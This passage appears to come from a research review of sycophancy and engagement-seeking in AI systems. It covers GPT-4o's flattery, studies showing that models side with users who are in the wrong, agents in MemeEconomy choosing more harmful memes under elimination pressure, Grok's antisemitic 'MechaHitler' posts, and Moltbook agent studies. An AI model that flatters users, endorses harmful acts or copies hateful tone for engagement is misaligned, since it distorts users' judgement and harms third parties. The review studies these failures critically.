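| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

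Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for agreement as weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But a weak preference can have a large effect under repeated optimization. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. That is close to the 60% in the earlier worked example, where a rare fault became dominant after about twenty rounds.

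The preference was also sometimes harmful. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, the gap also grew from 7.8 points when little was at stake for the user to 16.3 when a lot was.

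Of the three, Chatbot Arena is probably the most similar to ChatGPT's ratings, because its voters also judge answers to their own prompts. The large gap there fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that such ratings are the most biased. However, the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to raters, which could also explain the gap.

### What flattery does to users

The case for removing flattery from chatbots largely depends on whether it does more than make them pleasant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common flattery was and then tested its effects on people.

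Researchers gave 11 models three sets of prompts: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly in a dispute, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. Reddit users had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful acts. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's actions or plans 39% of the time. The models' rate was reported as 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points.

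The rates for advice and harmful acts exclude answers that took no clear side, which were the majority. The median model gave only 885 countable answers to the 3,027 requests for advice. The Reddit comparison also makes people look unusually strict, because the researchers chose only posts where the community had condemned the poster, but they got similar results using crowdworkers' judgements.

The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tests took place between March and August 2025. They used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew. So the withdrawn update was an extreme case of the sycophancy that ordinary chatbots already showed.

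In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either supported or criticized them. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table compares people who got support with people who got criticism.

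| Average rating on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

People also trusted the supportive AI 6–9% more. They described the supportive and critical AIs as objective about equally often, so many users apparently don't notice flattery. A third experiment, with 801 people, repeated the imagined disputes but told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants liked the reply more, but flattery affected their judgement about as much as it affected everyone else's.

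These experiments are good evidence that supportive answers change people's judgement and get better ratings. They don't show how supportive answers compare with balanced ones, because there was no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because people often took neutral answers as approval. The live experiment instead compared the supportive chatbot with one told to call the person's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few people would enjoy. Nobody knew who was right in the real conflicts, so criticism may have made some people feel too guilty, rather than support making them too confident.

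The 13% increase fits the New York Times report that users returned more often to version HH. But Cheng and colleagues measured people's stated intentions after they read one reply or had one conversation, not whether they came back.

### Is preference training really to blame?

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on preference training, the stage where a model learns from choices between answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. It compared each raw model with its versions after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and after preference training.

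The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The second measures how often it sides with a user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures habits such as validating users and avoiding direct guidance when they ask for advice. All the figures are percentages.

| Test | Model | Raw model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
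|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Abandoning a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Abandoning a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Siding with opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Siding with opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Flattering advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
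| Flattering advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Flattering advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was close to zero. Most of the flattering advice appeared between the raw model and the end of supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3's tendency to side with users' opinions then rose by another 11.7 points in a final stage that rewarded it on problems with checkable answers.

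Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished agreeing with a user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. That stage used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. The Reddit votes in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset scored lower than both the supervised fine-tuning data and the preference training data.

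This is weaker evidence against preference training as a cause of sycophancy than the title suggests. Larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the data for supervised fine-tuning, so they may have passed on their own sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data also triggered the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones.

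Part of the disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. They put a wrong suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, or objected after the model had answered.

Every raw model already shifted toward a suggestion in the prompt, and generally shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three raw models that the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. Fully trained models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had been least certain about, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been most certain about.

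This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2. These results fit Shapira and colleagues' proof that optimization can increase or reduce sycophancy depending on which answers score well. In their comparison, a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback was more sycophantic than the version before it.

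None of this rules out OpenAI's explanation. The company was comparing two versions of a model that had already gone through all these stages, and a new reward can make an existing habit worse wherever the habit came from. The 2026 studies also didn't test training on thumbs-up ratings from a product's users.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It also promised more ways for users to adjust ChatGPT's personality. In the second statement, OpenAI undertook to:

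- add sycophancy tests to its launch process
- block a launch over problems with behaviour or personality, even if the A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI's promise to block launches addresses the decision that went wrong in April, if managers follow it. Georgetown Law noted that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

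Long-term satisfaction could be a better target than a thumbs-up, depending on how OpenAI measures it. Counting return visits may not help, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments wanted to return to the flattering AI. Asking users a month later whether the advice worked would be more informative, but far fewer people would answer.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models not to be sycophantic, as it did before the April update. Its policy on engagement is less clear. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and OpenAI aimed to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's summary of the Times investigation. OpenAI also restored a warmer tone and a choice of personalities because users missed GPT-4o. A target for daily users gives managers a reason to prefer whichever version people return to, though it doesn't mean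 that OpenAI trains its models on engagement.

Replacing users' ratings with an AI judge wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

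Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the earlier example with three changes, this would be 0.1 points, which exactly cancels the advantage of flattery. But the share of flattering answers would return to the starting 10%, rather than the 0.07% reached under the old rewards. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when users only hint at what they believe.

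Personalization may separately increase sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Adding a conversation with a different person also increased it, while adding a long, impersonal analytical text slightly reduced it. The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so changing the training rewards might not remove this effect.

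## Engagement as an instruction: a simulated network and Grok on X

A developer can push a model toward engagement without any training by adding "keep it engaging" to the prompt. The model then relies on what it already associates with engaging writing. For example, it might start making jokes, and if its readers hate jokes, it can find out only by seeing how many likes, votes or clicks its posts get.

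An instruction should also affect behaviour from the first post, whereas learning from likes takes time and depends on which posts get liked. Many simulations give agents both a goal and a score, which makes it hard to tell which one changed their behaviour.

### A simulated network with a coach

In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) built a network of 30 agents that discussed climate change for 15 rounds. All of them ran on GPT-4o mini, whose weights stayed fixed. In each round, every agent took three actions, choosing from public posts, comments, private messages and doing nothing. The agents then voted on each other's posts and comments.

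The simulation scored agents on five things: social interaction, information seeking, self-presentation, coordination and emotional support. An agent's total reward was a weighted average of the five, and the weights determined what kind of user it was. Likes counted directly only toward self-presentation:

self-presentation reward = (1 − β) × (posts / actions) + β × F

F = ½ × [1 + tanh(net likes per post / (number of agents − 1))]

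Net likes are likes minus dislikes, and β is how much votes matter compared with posting a lot. Tanh is a smooth curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. F is 0.5 for a post that nobody votes on, 0.88 if all 29 other agents like it and 0.12 if they all dislike it.

This formula rewards posting more than it rewards being liked, unless β is high. With β = 0.5, an agent that uses one of its three actions to write a post everybody likes scores 0.61, while an agent that writes three posts and gets no votes scores 0.75. The first agent scores higher only if β is above about 0.64.

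### How the coaching reached the agents

Before each round, the agent got a planning prompt with its latest reward scores, its best round so far and what it had done in that round. The prompt also defined the rewards, gave the agent the sole goal of increasing the ones it valued most, and included practical advice. For example, agents that valued self-presentation were told to write at least one short post and end it with a clear question.

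In some runs, a second prompt made the language model act as a strategy coach. The coach compared the agent's scores with its targets and wrote three to five one-sentence tips. Each tip specified an action, a topic, a tone and a person or post to respond to. A tip might be to leave a supportive comment on the most-liked post about carbon taxes. The software pasted the tips into the planning prompt, with an instruction that the agent must follow them.

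Scores generally rose over the 15 rounds both with and without the coach. Coaching sped up early progress on some rewards, but by the end it had clearly helped only with coordination and emotional support. On the other rewards, final scores with and without coaching were similar, given how much they varied. Coached agents also ended up with more connections. Schneider and colleagues call the overall gains modest.

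Agents in both groups saw their reward scores, so the comparison tests only the effect of the coach. The rise in scores without a coach doesn't show that agents learned from likes, because they may have just followed the advice in the prompt, and some rewards depended heavily on what other agents did. A better test would give some agents another agent's scores and check whether they improved as much as agents that saw their own. The researchers also measured only rewards and network structure, so it's unclear whether the posts became more sensational or less accurate.

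### Threatening agents with elimination

In another simulation, changing the instructions had a large and immediate effect. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had agents choose memes about real news events and a community to post them in. Each choice earned simulated karma, a score modelled on Reddit's upvotes and downvotes. Some memes were harmful, for example because they used slurs or presented invented claims about a public figure as fact. The prompt warned that such memes might be removed.

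Under the high-pressure version of the prompt, an agent could stay in the market only if it hit a financial target. All ten models tested chose harmful memes more often with this prompt, by 14.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's share of harmful memes rose from 39% to 61%. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to this elimination rule rather than to the reward or the threatening language.

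Sakib and colleagues found no gradual drift toward harmful memes over the rounds, and concluded that the agents adopted this strategy from the start. Averaged across all ten models, the trend under pressure was almost exactly zero. The evidence on any single model is weak, however. GPT-5.1's harmful share under pressure rose by about 1.2 points per round, which would add up to a large increase, but the estimate was too noisy to be statistically significant.

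The models' returns also gave them little reason to choose more harmful memes. Six of the ten models earned lower returns under pressure than without it, and GPT-5.1's return fell by more than 80%. In tournaments between agents, harmful choices stayed common even after the simulated moderators had removed a meme. So the increase probably came from the instruction, combined with the models' existing association of edgy content with popularity, rather than from anything the agents learned from their karma.

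### What happens without a ranking algorithm

Agents may also respond to counts without being told to seek them. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a platform on which GPT-4o mini played 500 users based on respondents to a US election survey. The users could write posts about the news, repost other people's posts and follow each other, but they weren't told to become popular.

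The network still developed three familiar problems. About 92% of follows were within the same political group, judging by the paper's index of cross-party ties. The top 10% of users had at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan users got slightly more followers and reposts (correlations of about 0.1).

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. But on their basic platform, half of each user's timeline consisted of popular posts by people the user didn't follow. A version that showed the newest posts by those people instead provides better evidence. Political separation was no lower in that version, and the link between partisanship and popularity was stronger. However, attention was much less concentrated, so popularity ranking had caused a good deal of the inequality in attention.

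The researchers also tested a version that hid follower and repost counts.

| Version | Most followers for one user | Most reposts | Reposting rather than writing | Follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic platform | 203 | 243 | 52.5% | 73.6% |
| Newest posts instead of popular ones | 56 | 57 | 53.9% | 69.5% |
| Counts hidden | 190 | 169 | 58.6% | 81.5% |

Hiding the counts made agents somewhat more willing to follow and repost, apparently because they had been using follower counts to judge who was worth following. Political separation and the advantage of partisan users hardly changed, so the counts weren't the main cause of either. The study measured what agents shared and whom they followed, so it doesn't show whether seeing counts changed how they wrote.

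The political separation may partly reflect how language models simulate people. In earlier work that Schneider and colleagues use as a benchmark, Chang and colleagues found that models exaggerate people's preference for connecting with others who share their politics.

### Simulations that come closer to testing likes

In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) measured how a feed ranked by likes affects what agents write. Groups of 12 agents posted about platform policy for six rounds and voted on each other's posts. In one condition, each agent saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes, while agents in the control condition saw only the topic. By the last round, posts by agents with the feed were slightly more alike in wording than posts by agents without it, by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

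The effect appeared for six of the seven small models tested, so it's probably real. But the control group saw no posts, and agents could have picked up each other's words from any feed, ranked or not. Usman and Williamson acknowledge this and suggest adding a group that sees an unranked feed.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) describes a simulated political influence campaign. Ten agents promoted a candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary users, and chose their actions partly based on the reshares and comments their earlier posts had received. In the most elaborate condition, the ten agents also met every five rounds to review engagement figures and agree on a strategy.

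These meetings added surprisingly little, since agents coordinated almost as closely when the prompt only told them who their teammates were. However, every group saw feedback on its own posts, so the experiment can't show what the agents would have done without that feedback.

In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, agents were much more likely to react to posts that already had many likes and reshares. The researchers didn't assign these counts at random, so those posts may simply have been more appealing. They did vary the instructions, however. Agents liked posts in 4–10% of their actions when they had no information about what other users did. Adding one sentence to the prompt that described liking as the usual way to respond, without ordering agents to do it, raised this to 15–25%.

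### Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025, a few lines in a prompt seem to have contributed to a much more serious failure on a real platform. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on X. On 8 July it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the problem to an update that accidentally brought back old instructions about how Grok should interpret and answer posts. xAI made the update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and it was live for 16 hours. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

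xAI said it found the responsible lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes part of a system to see what changes. Here, that would mean deleting lines from the prompt, giving Grok the same posts again and checking whether the offensive replies stopped. xAI blamed three instructions:

- to be blunt and not worry about offending people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
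- "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post had already said

According to xAI, these lines sometimes made Grok ignore its core values to be engaging and reinforce hateful views already in a thread. The company said the instruction about tone and context in particular made Grok follow earlier posts instead of refusing.

Testing different prompts on a fixed model should give a clearer answer than OpenAI could offer for its GPT-4o update, where several parts of the training had changed together. But xAI's statement included no figures from the tests. Three lines can be present or absent in eight combinations, and a count of offensive replies for each would show how much the engagement line mattered. Without those counts, it's possible that the line about tone caused most of the offensive replies, because a chatbot that copies the tone of a neo-Nazi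 thread will write something vile even if it has no instruction to be engaging.

xAI also had an obvious interest in blaming a few stray lines rather than its model. After the incident, it removed the old code and reworked the whole system, so Grok's later behaviour doesn't reveal which change fixed the problem.

### Other explanations

Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and that people had manipulated it. This partly fits xAI's later account, since a bot that matches the tone of a thread is easy to provoke. But Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references were unprovoked, so manipulation can't explain all of them.

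Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told PolitiFact that Grok had learned partly from X posts, where misinformation and conspiracy theories are common. That training could explain why Grok produced such text so readily, but not why the problem peaked on 8 July, unless the model had also changed. Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days earlier, so a change to the model is possible, though xAI ruled it out as the cause. Mahadevan also said that a single sentence in a prompt can transform a chatbot's answers, which supports xAI's explanation.

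The most likely explanation combines these accounts: the model had learned to imitate extremist posts, its usual instructions mostly kept it from doing so, and the old lines weakened that protection.

Whichever line did the most harm, Grok was following an instruction. Nothing in xAI's account suggests that Grok saw the likes on its replies or that they influenced what it wrote next. Telling it to be engaging was enough to make it act on its own idea of what X users enjoy. Users' reactions could influence a bot if the system fed them back to it, as the simulated campaign did with reshares and comments, or if the bot was later trained on popular replies.

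Popular content can also affect a chatbot through search. A week after the incident, xAI explained that its newer model, Grok 4, had been searching the web when users asked for its surname, and had found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", according to Willison (2025). People had made the meme popular by sharing it, and Grok could repeat it without seeing any likes. The blog post *No Grok No* similarly suggests that the sources Grok retrieved, rather than its prompt, may have driven some of its partisan answers.

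## Moltbook: upvotes on a social network of AI agents

Grok wrote for people, apparently without seeing how many likes its replies got. On Moltbook, a social network modelled on Reddit, AI agents write, read and vote on the posts, and each agent can look up its own scores. Moltbook therefore seems a good place to test whether votes change what agents write, but two studies of its first weeks reached opposite conclusions.

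Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*). De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*) counted about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented by 6 October, out of more than 1.5 million registered. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 and then fell more than tenfold. Each day, the site was still getting roughly 10,000 new posts but only a few dozen new agents.

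### How an upvote could reach an agent

The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. It wakes the agent at regular intervals, and each waking is called a heartbeat. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), once the owner installs an instruction file from Moltbook, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and works through it. It reads the feed, may comment or post, and then stops until the next heartbeat.

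Votes on Moltbook don't change the model's weights, so they can affect an agent's writing only through in-context adaptation. The feed can rank posts by score, which determines what the agent sees. Each agent has karma, a running total of the approval its posts and comments have received. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a karma leaderboard on the homepage. The agent can also check the scores of its own posts and save a note about them.

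Whether the agent still has that note the next day depends on how its owner set it up. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no lasting memory between sessions, but Wilson and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents that kept one long session going, with older material condensed into a summary. In the simulated network with a coach, the software put each agent's scores into its prompt every round, but nobody guarantees this on Moltbook.

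Votes can also influence an agent through its owner. An owner who sees a post get many upvotes can rewrite the agent's instructions or tell it to write more posts like that one. Someone who had only the posts and scores would find it hard to tell whether the owner had intervened or the agent had learned from its upvotes.

### MoltNet: drifting away from the persona

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected a month of data on 148,000 agents and over a million posts. To test whether upvotes pull agents away from their personas (the descriptions on their profiles), they used 9,214 agents that had a description of at least 50 characters and at least three posts, one of them with a positive score. They found each agent's most upvoted post, then compared the posts before it and the posts after it with the agent's description.

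To measure similarity, the researchers used a small language model to convert each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, then calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Average similarity to the persona fell from 0.345 before the top post to 0.256 after it. Similarity fell for 71% of the agents, and agents whose top post had scored especially well were more likely to drift.

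Feng and colleagues concluded that social rewards cause drift. They also reported that rewards make agents post more. Their evidence was that high-karma agents had written about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one, compared with about 35% for low-karma agents.

This second result is weaker than it looks. If votes had no effect and the top post were equally likely to come anywhere in an agent's history, an agent with three posts would on average write a third of them after its top post, and an agent with thirty would write 48%. Agents with very little karma had often posted only a few times, so some of the gap would appear even if no agent responded to votes.

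### What else could explain the drift

The drift test has no comparison group, and agents' posts were becoming less like their personas anyway. In another part of the study, Feng and colleagues measured this among agents that were active for at least a week. The average similarity of everything these agents had written so far, including comments, was 0.509 after one day and 0.476 after seven. Because these are running averages, the later writing must have been even less similar. If the decline was steady and agents wrote the same amount each day, similarity on the seventh day alone would be about 0.44. An agent's posts would therefore tend to be further from its persona after almost any given post than before it, whether or not that post was popular.

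Spam probably made this worse. Moltbook agents had a token-trading system called mbc-20, in which an agent "minted" tokens by posting a line of code. These posts made up 57% of the dataset. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. Feng and colleagues don't mention removing them from the drift test.

An agent that wrote a few ordinary posts and then joined the minting would seem to lose its persona, even if its ordinary posts didn't change. Suppose its ordinary posts have a similarity of 0.35 to its description and its minting posts only 0.05. If 30% of the posts after its most upvoted one are minting posts, the average similarity falls from 0.35 to 0.26, about the drop Feng and colleagues found.

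It's also doubtful that most agents had much of a persona to lose. When the researchers paired posts and comments with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents, the median similarity was 0.49, higher than the average similarity in the drift test even before the top post. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they cover different mixtures of text. However, the researchers also found that only 6% of posts were clearly related to the posting agent's stated interests.

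A simple check would be to repeat the test with a randomly chosen post from each agent instead of the most upvoted one. If similarity fell by just as much, the upvotes would not explain the drop.

Even if agents did drift from their personas after getting upvotes, that wouldn't show they were learning what earns upvotes. For example, an agent with a gardening persona might get 50 upvotes for a post about consciousness, then spend the rest of the week minting tokens. It would have drifted from its persona without becoming more likely to write the kind of post that did well.

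### The net progress test

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for movement toward the posts that did well. They divided each agent's posts, in order, into windows of ten. Within a window, they took the top 30% and the bottom 30% by score, which is three posts each, and averaged the embeddings of each group. They did the same for the whole window and for the next ten posts. Their measure is:

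net progress = [d(next, bottom) − d(current, bottom)] − [d(next, top) − d(current, top)]

Here d is the distance between two averages, calculated as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The first bracket measures how far the agent moved away from its least successful posts, and the second measures how far it moved away from its most successful ones. Net progress is positive if the agent's writing shifted toward what scored well.

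Suppose the current window is 0.20 from both groups, and the next window is 0.32 from the bottom group and 0.25 from the top group. The agent has moved away from both, perhaps because it changed the subject, but it is now closer to the top group than to the bottom group. Its net progress is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07.

The researchers then shuffled the scores among the ten posts in each window and calculated net progress again. Shuffling removes only the link between posts and scores. The posts and their order stay the same, so a general drift over time or a wave of spam affects the real and shuffled results alike. MoltNet's test lacks this kind of control.

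Net progress was centred on zero, and the real and shuffled results overlapped almost perfectly. Li and colleagues found the same when they compared short sequences of words instead of embeddings, and concluded that agents ignore feedback from the community.

They ran a similar test on comments. After an agent commented on a post, its next twenty posts were no more similar to that post than its previous twenty had been. The result was much the same for random posts from the same day. An agent has presumably read any post it comments on. If having a whole post in the prompt doesn't visibly affect what an agent writes later, a vote count next to a post probably doesn't affect it much either.

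### What the net progress test could miss

The test is better designed than MoltNet's, but it could easily miss a weak effect because it sorts posts by score, and most scores on Moltbook are zero or close to it. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 54% of posts had no upvotes. If six posts in a window have a score of zero, the "bottom three" are chosen arbitrarily from those six. If nine do, two of the "top three" are also chosen arbitrarily.

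Windows like these dilute any real effect. Suppose only one window in five has enough votes to sort its posts properly, and agents have an average net progress of 0.05 in those windows and zero in the rest. The average over all windows would be 0.01, which would be hard to see when comparing two wide, overlapping distributions.

Embeddings mainly capture what a text is about, so they could also easily miss a change in tone as small as the rise in outrage that Brady and colleagues linked to likes on Twitter. Measuring net progress also requires at least twenty posts per agent, while the average agent in MoltNet's data had written seven. Agents with twenty or more posts may be the most automated and the least likely to check their scores.

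The two studies therefore don't really contradict each other. Agents' posts moved away from their profiles without noticeably moving toward what had been upvoted. The first finding has several likely causes besides votes. The second rules out a large effect of votes on frequent posters, but not a small one.

### Upvotes carry little information

Zerhoudi and colleagues, most of them at the University of Passau, suggest a third explanation, that agents may have had almost nothing to learn from the votes. They analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. The correlation between a post's length in words and its upvotes was 0.063, so length accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in upvotes. Including a link made even less difference. The number of comments was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.317, probably because posts that are easy to see get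 more of both.

Karma was just as uninformative. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points and only four posts. De Marzo and colleagues found that downvotes made up only 0.3% of votes, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues put the usual share on Reddit at 10–20%. An agent therefore can't tell whether others disliked its post or never saw it.

The claim that content hardly matters is slightly overstated. Length and links are crude measures of content, and an ordinary correlation can be low because a few posts have thousands of votes and most have none. In the same data, 17% of posts with up to ten words got a response, compared with 85% of posts with 500 words or more. Some of that gap may come from very short minting posts that nobody answered.

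Subject matter also makes some difference to upvotes. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) found that posts about philosophy got 1.58 times as many upvotes as others, after allowing for the attention they had already received. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that posts on themes suggested in Moltbook's own instructions averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for the rest. An agent that tracked its scores might therefore learn to write about philosophy or about helping its owner, but it would need hundreds of posts to do so because so few get any votes.

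Agents may also have had no reason to look at their scores. Until about 1 March, Moltbook's checklist didn't include checking one's own posts for replies, and 91% of authors never commented under their own posts. Much of the data in both MoltNet and the net progress study comes from before that date. If the scores never entered the agents' prompts, the agents had no feedback to adapt to, and they might have adapted if they had received it.

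### What happened when upvoting became a step

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to identify six changes and compared behaviour before and after each one. The first, a limit on comments, had no visible effect. The table shows the other five.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with at least one comment fell from 90% to 32% |
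| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first day | Actions per new agent fell from 33 to 4 |
| 14 February | Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | Such posts fell by 83%, but only from 40.5% to 35.7% of posts there |
| 25 February | Maths puzzles before posts become visible, and looser rules on following | Posts per day rose from 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About 1 March | Redesigned checklist | Posts per day fell from 33,868 to 17,616 |

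They conclude that agents obey hard limits and follow explicit steps in the checklist, but ignore general advice. Upvoting is one of their main examples. The instruction file had long recommended upvoting good posts, but the checklist didn't include it. The March redesign added an instruction to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy".

It's unclear whether the new instruction had any effect on upvoting. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Zerhoudi and colleagues emphasize the rise for comments, which they describe as a 10.7% increase. But they had only four days of data after the change, and the rates had already varied by much more than this. Over the whole 40 days, 2.7% of comments and 46% of posts got an upvote. Posts from the last few days also had less time to collect votes.

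Other parts of the theory have better support, but the distinction between rules and advice isn't clear-cut. If Moltbook's server blocked new agents after a few comments, the drop on 8 February would have happened whether or not any agent read the rule. The redesigned checklist also included the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". Zerhoudi and colleagues credit this line with halving the number of posts, even though it is advice rather than a limit. Some of that fall may have reversed the surge a few days earlier.

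All the agents received each change at about the same time, so there was no comparison group, and the token flood began during the same weeks. Moltbook controls the file, so it could easily serve the new checklist to a random half of agents first and get much clearer answers.

### How much of Moltbook was people?

In its first days, Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. If people wrote these posts or told agents to write them, their popularity is weak evidence of what agents choose to write or upvote.

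Ning Li tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent on a fixed schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person will prompt it to post at irregular times. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed agents with a value below 0.5 as autonomous (15% of 9,838 agents) and those with a value above 1 as human-influenced (55%).

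Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six viral themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The earliest posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents with irregular timing. The first anti-human manifestos came from an agent whose timing was in the middle range. The manifestos' share of posts fell sevenfold after a 44-hour shutdown in early February, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Talk of "my human" echoed a phrase in Moltbook's instructions, and the evidence on secret languages was unclear.

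Irregular timing is weak evidence that a human is operating an agent, however. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their study were also irregular, but these agents acted in bursts, often with less than a minute between actions, which suggests that scripts were running them. Li tested the method mainly against the shutdown, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of what followed. One passage says the human-operated agents came back first, making up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours. Another says agents on a fixed schedule resumed before their owners returned.

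Other evidence of human interference is stronger. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open, and the news site 404 Media found that this let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

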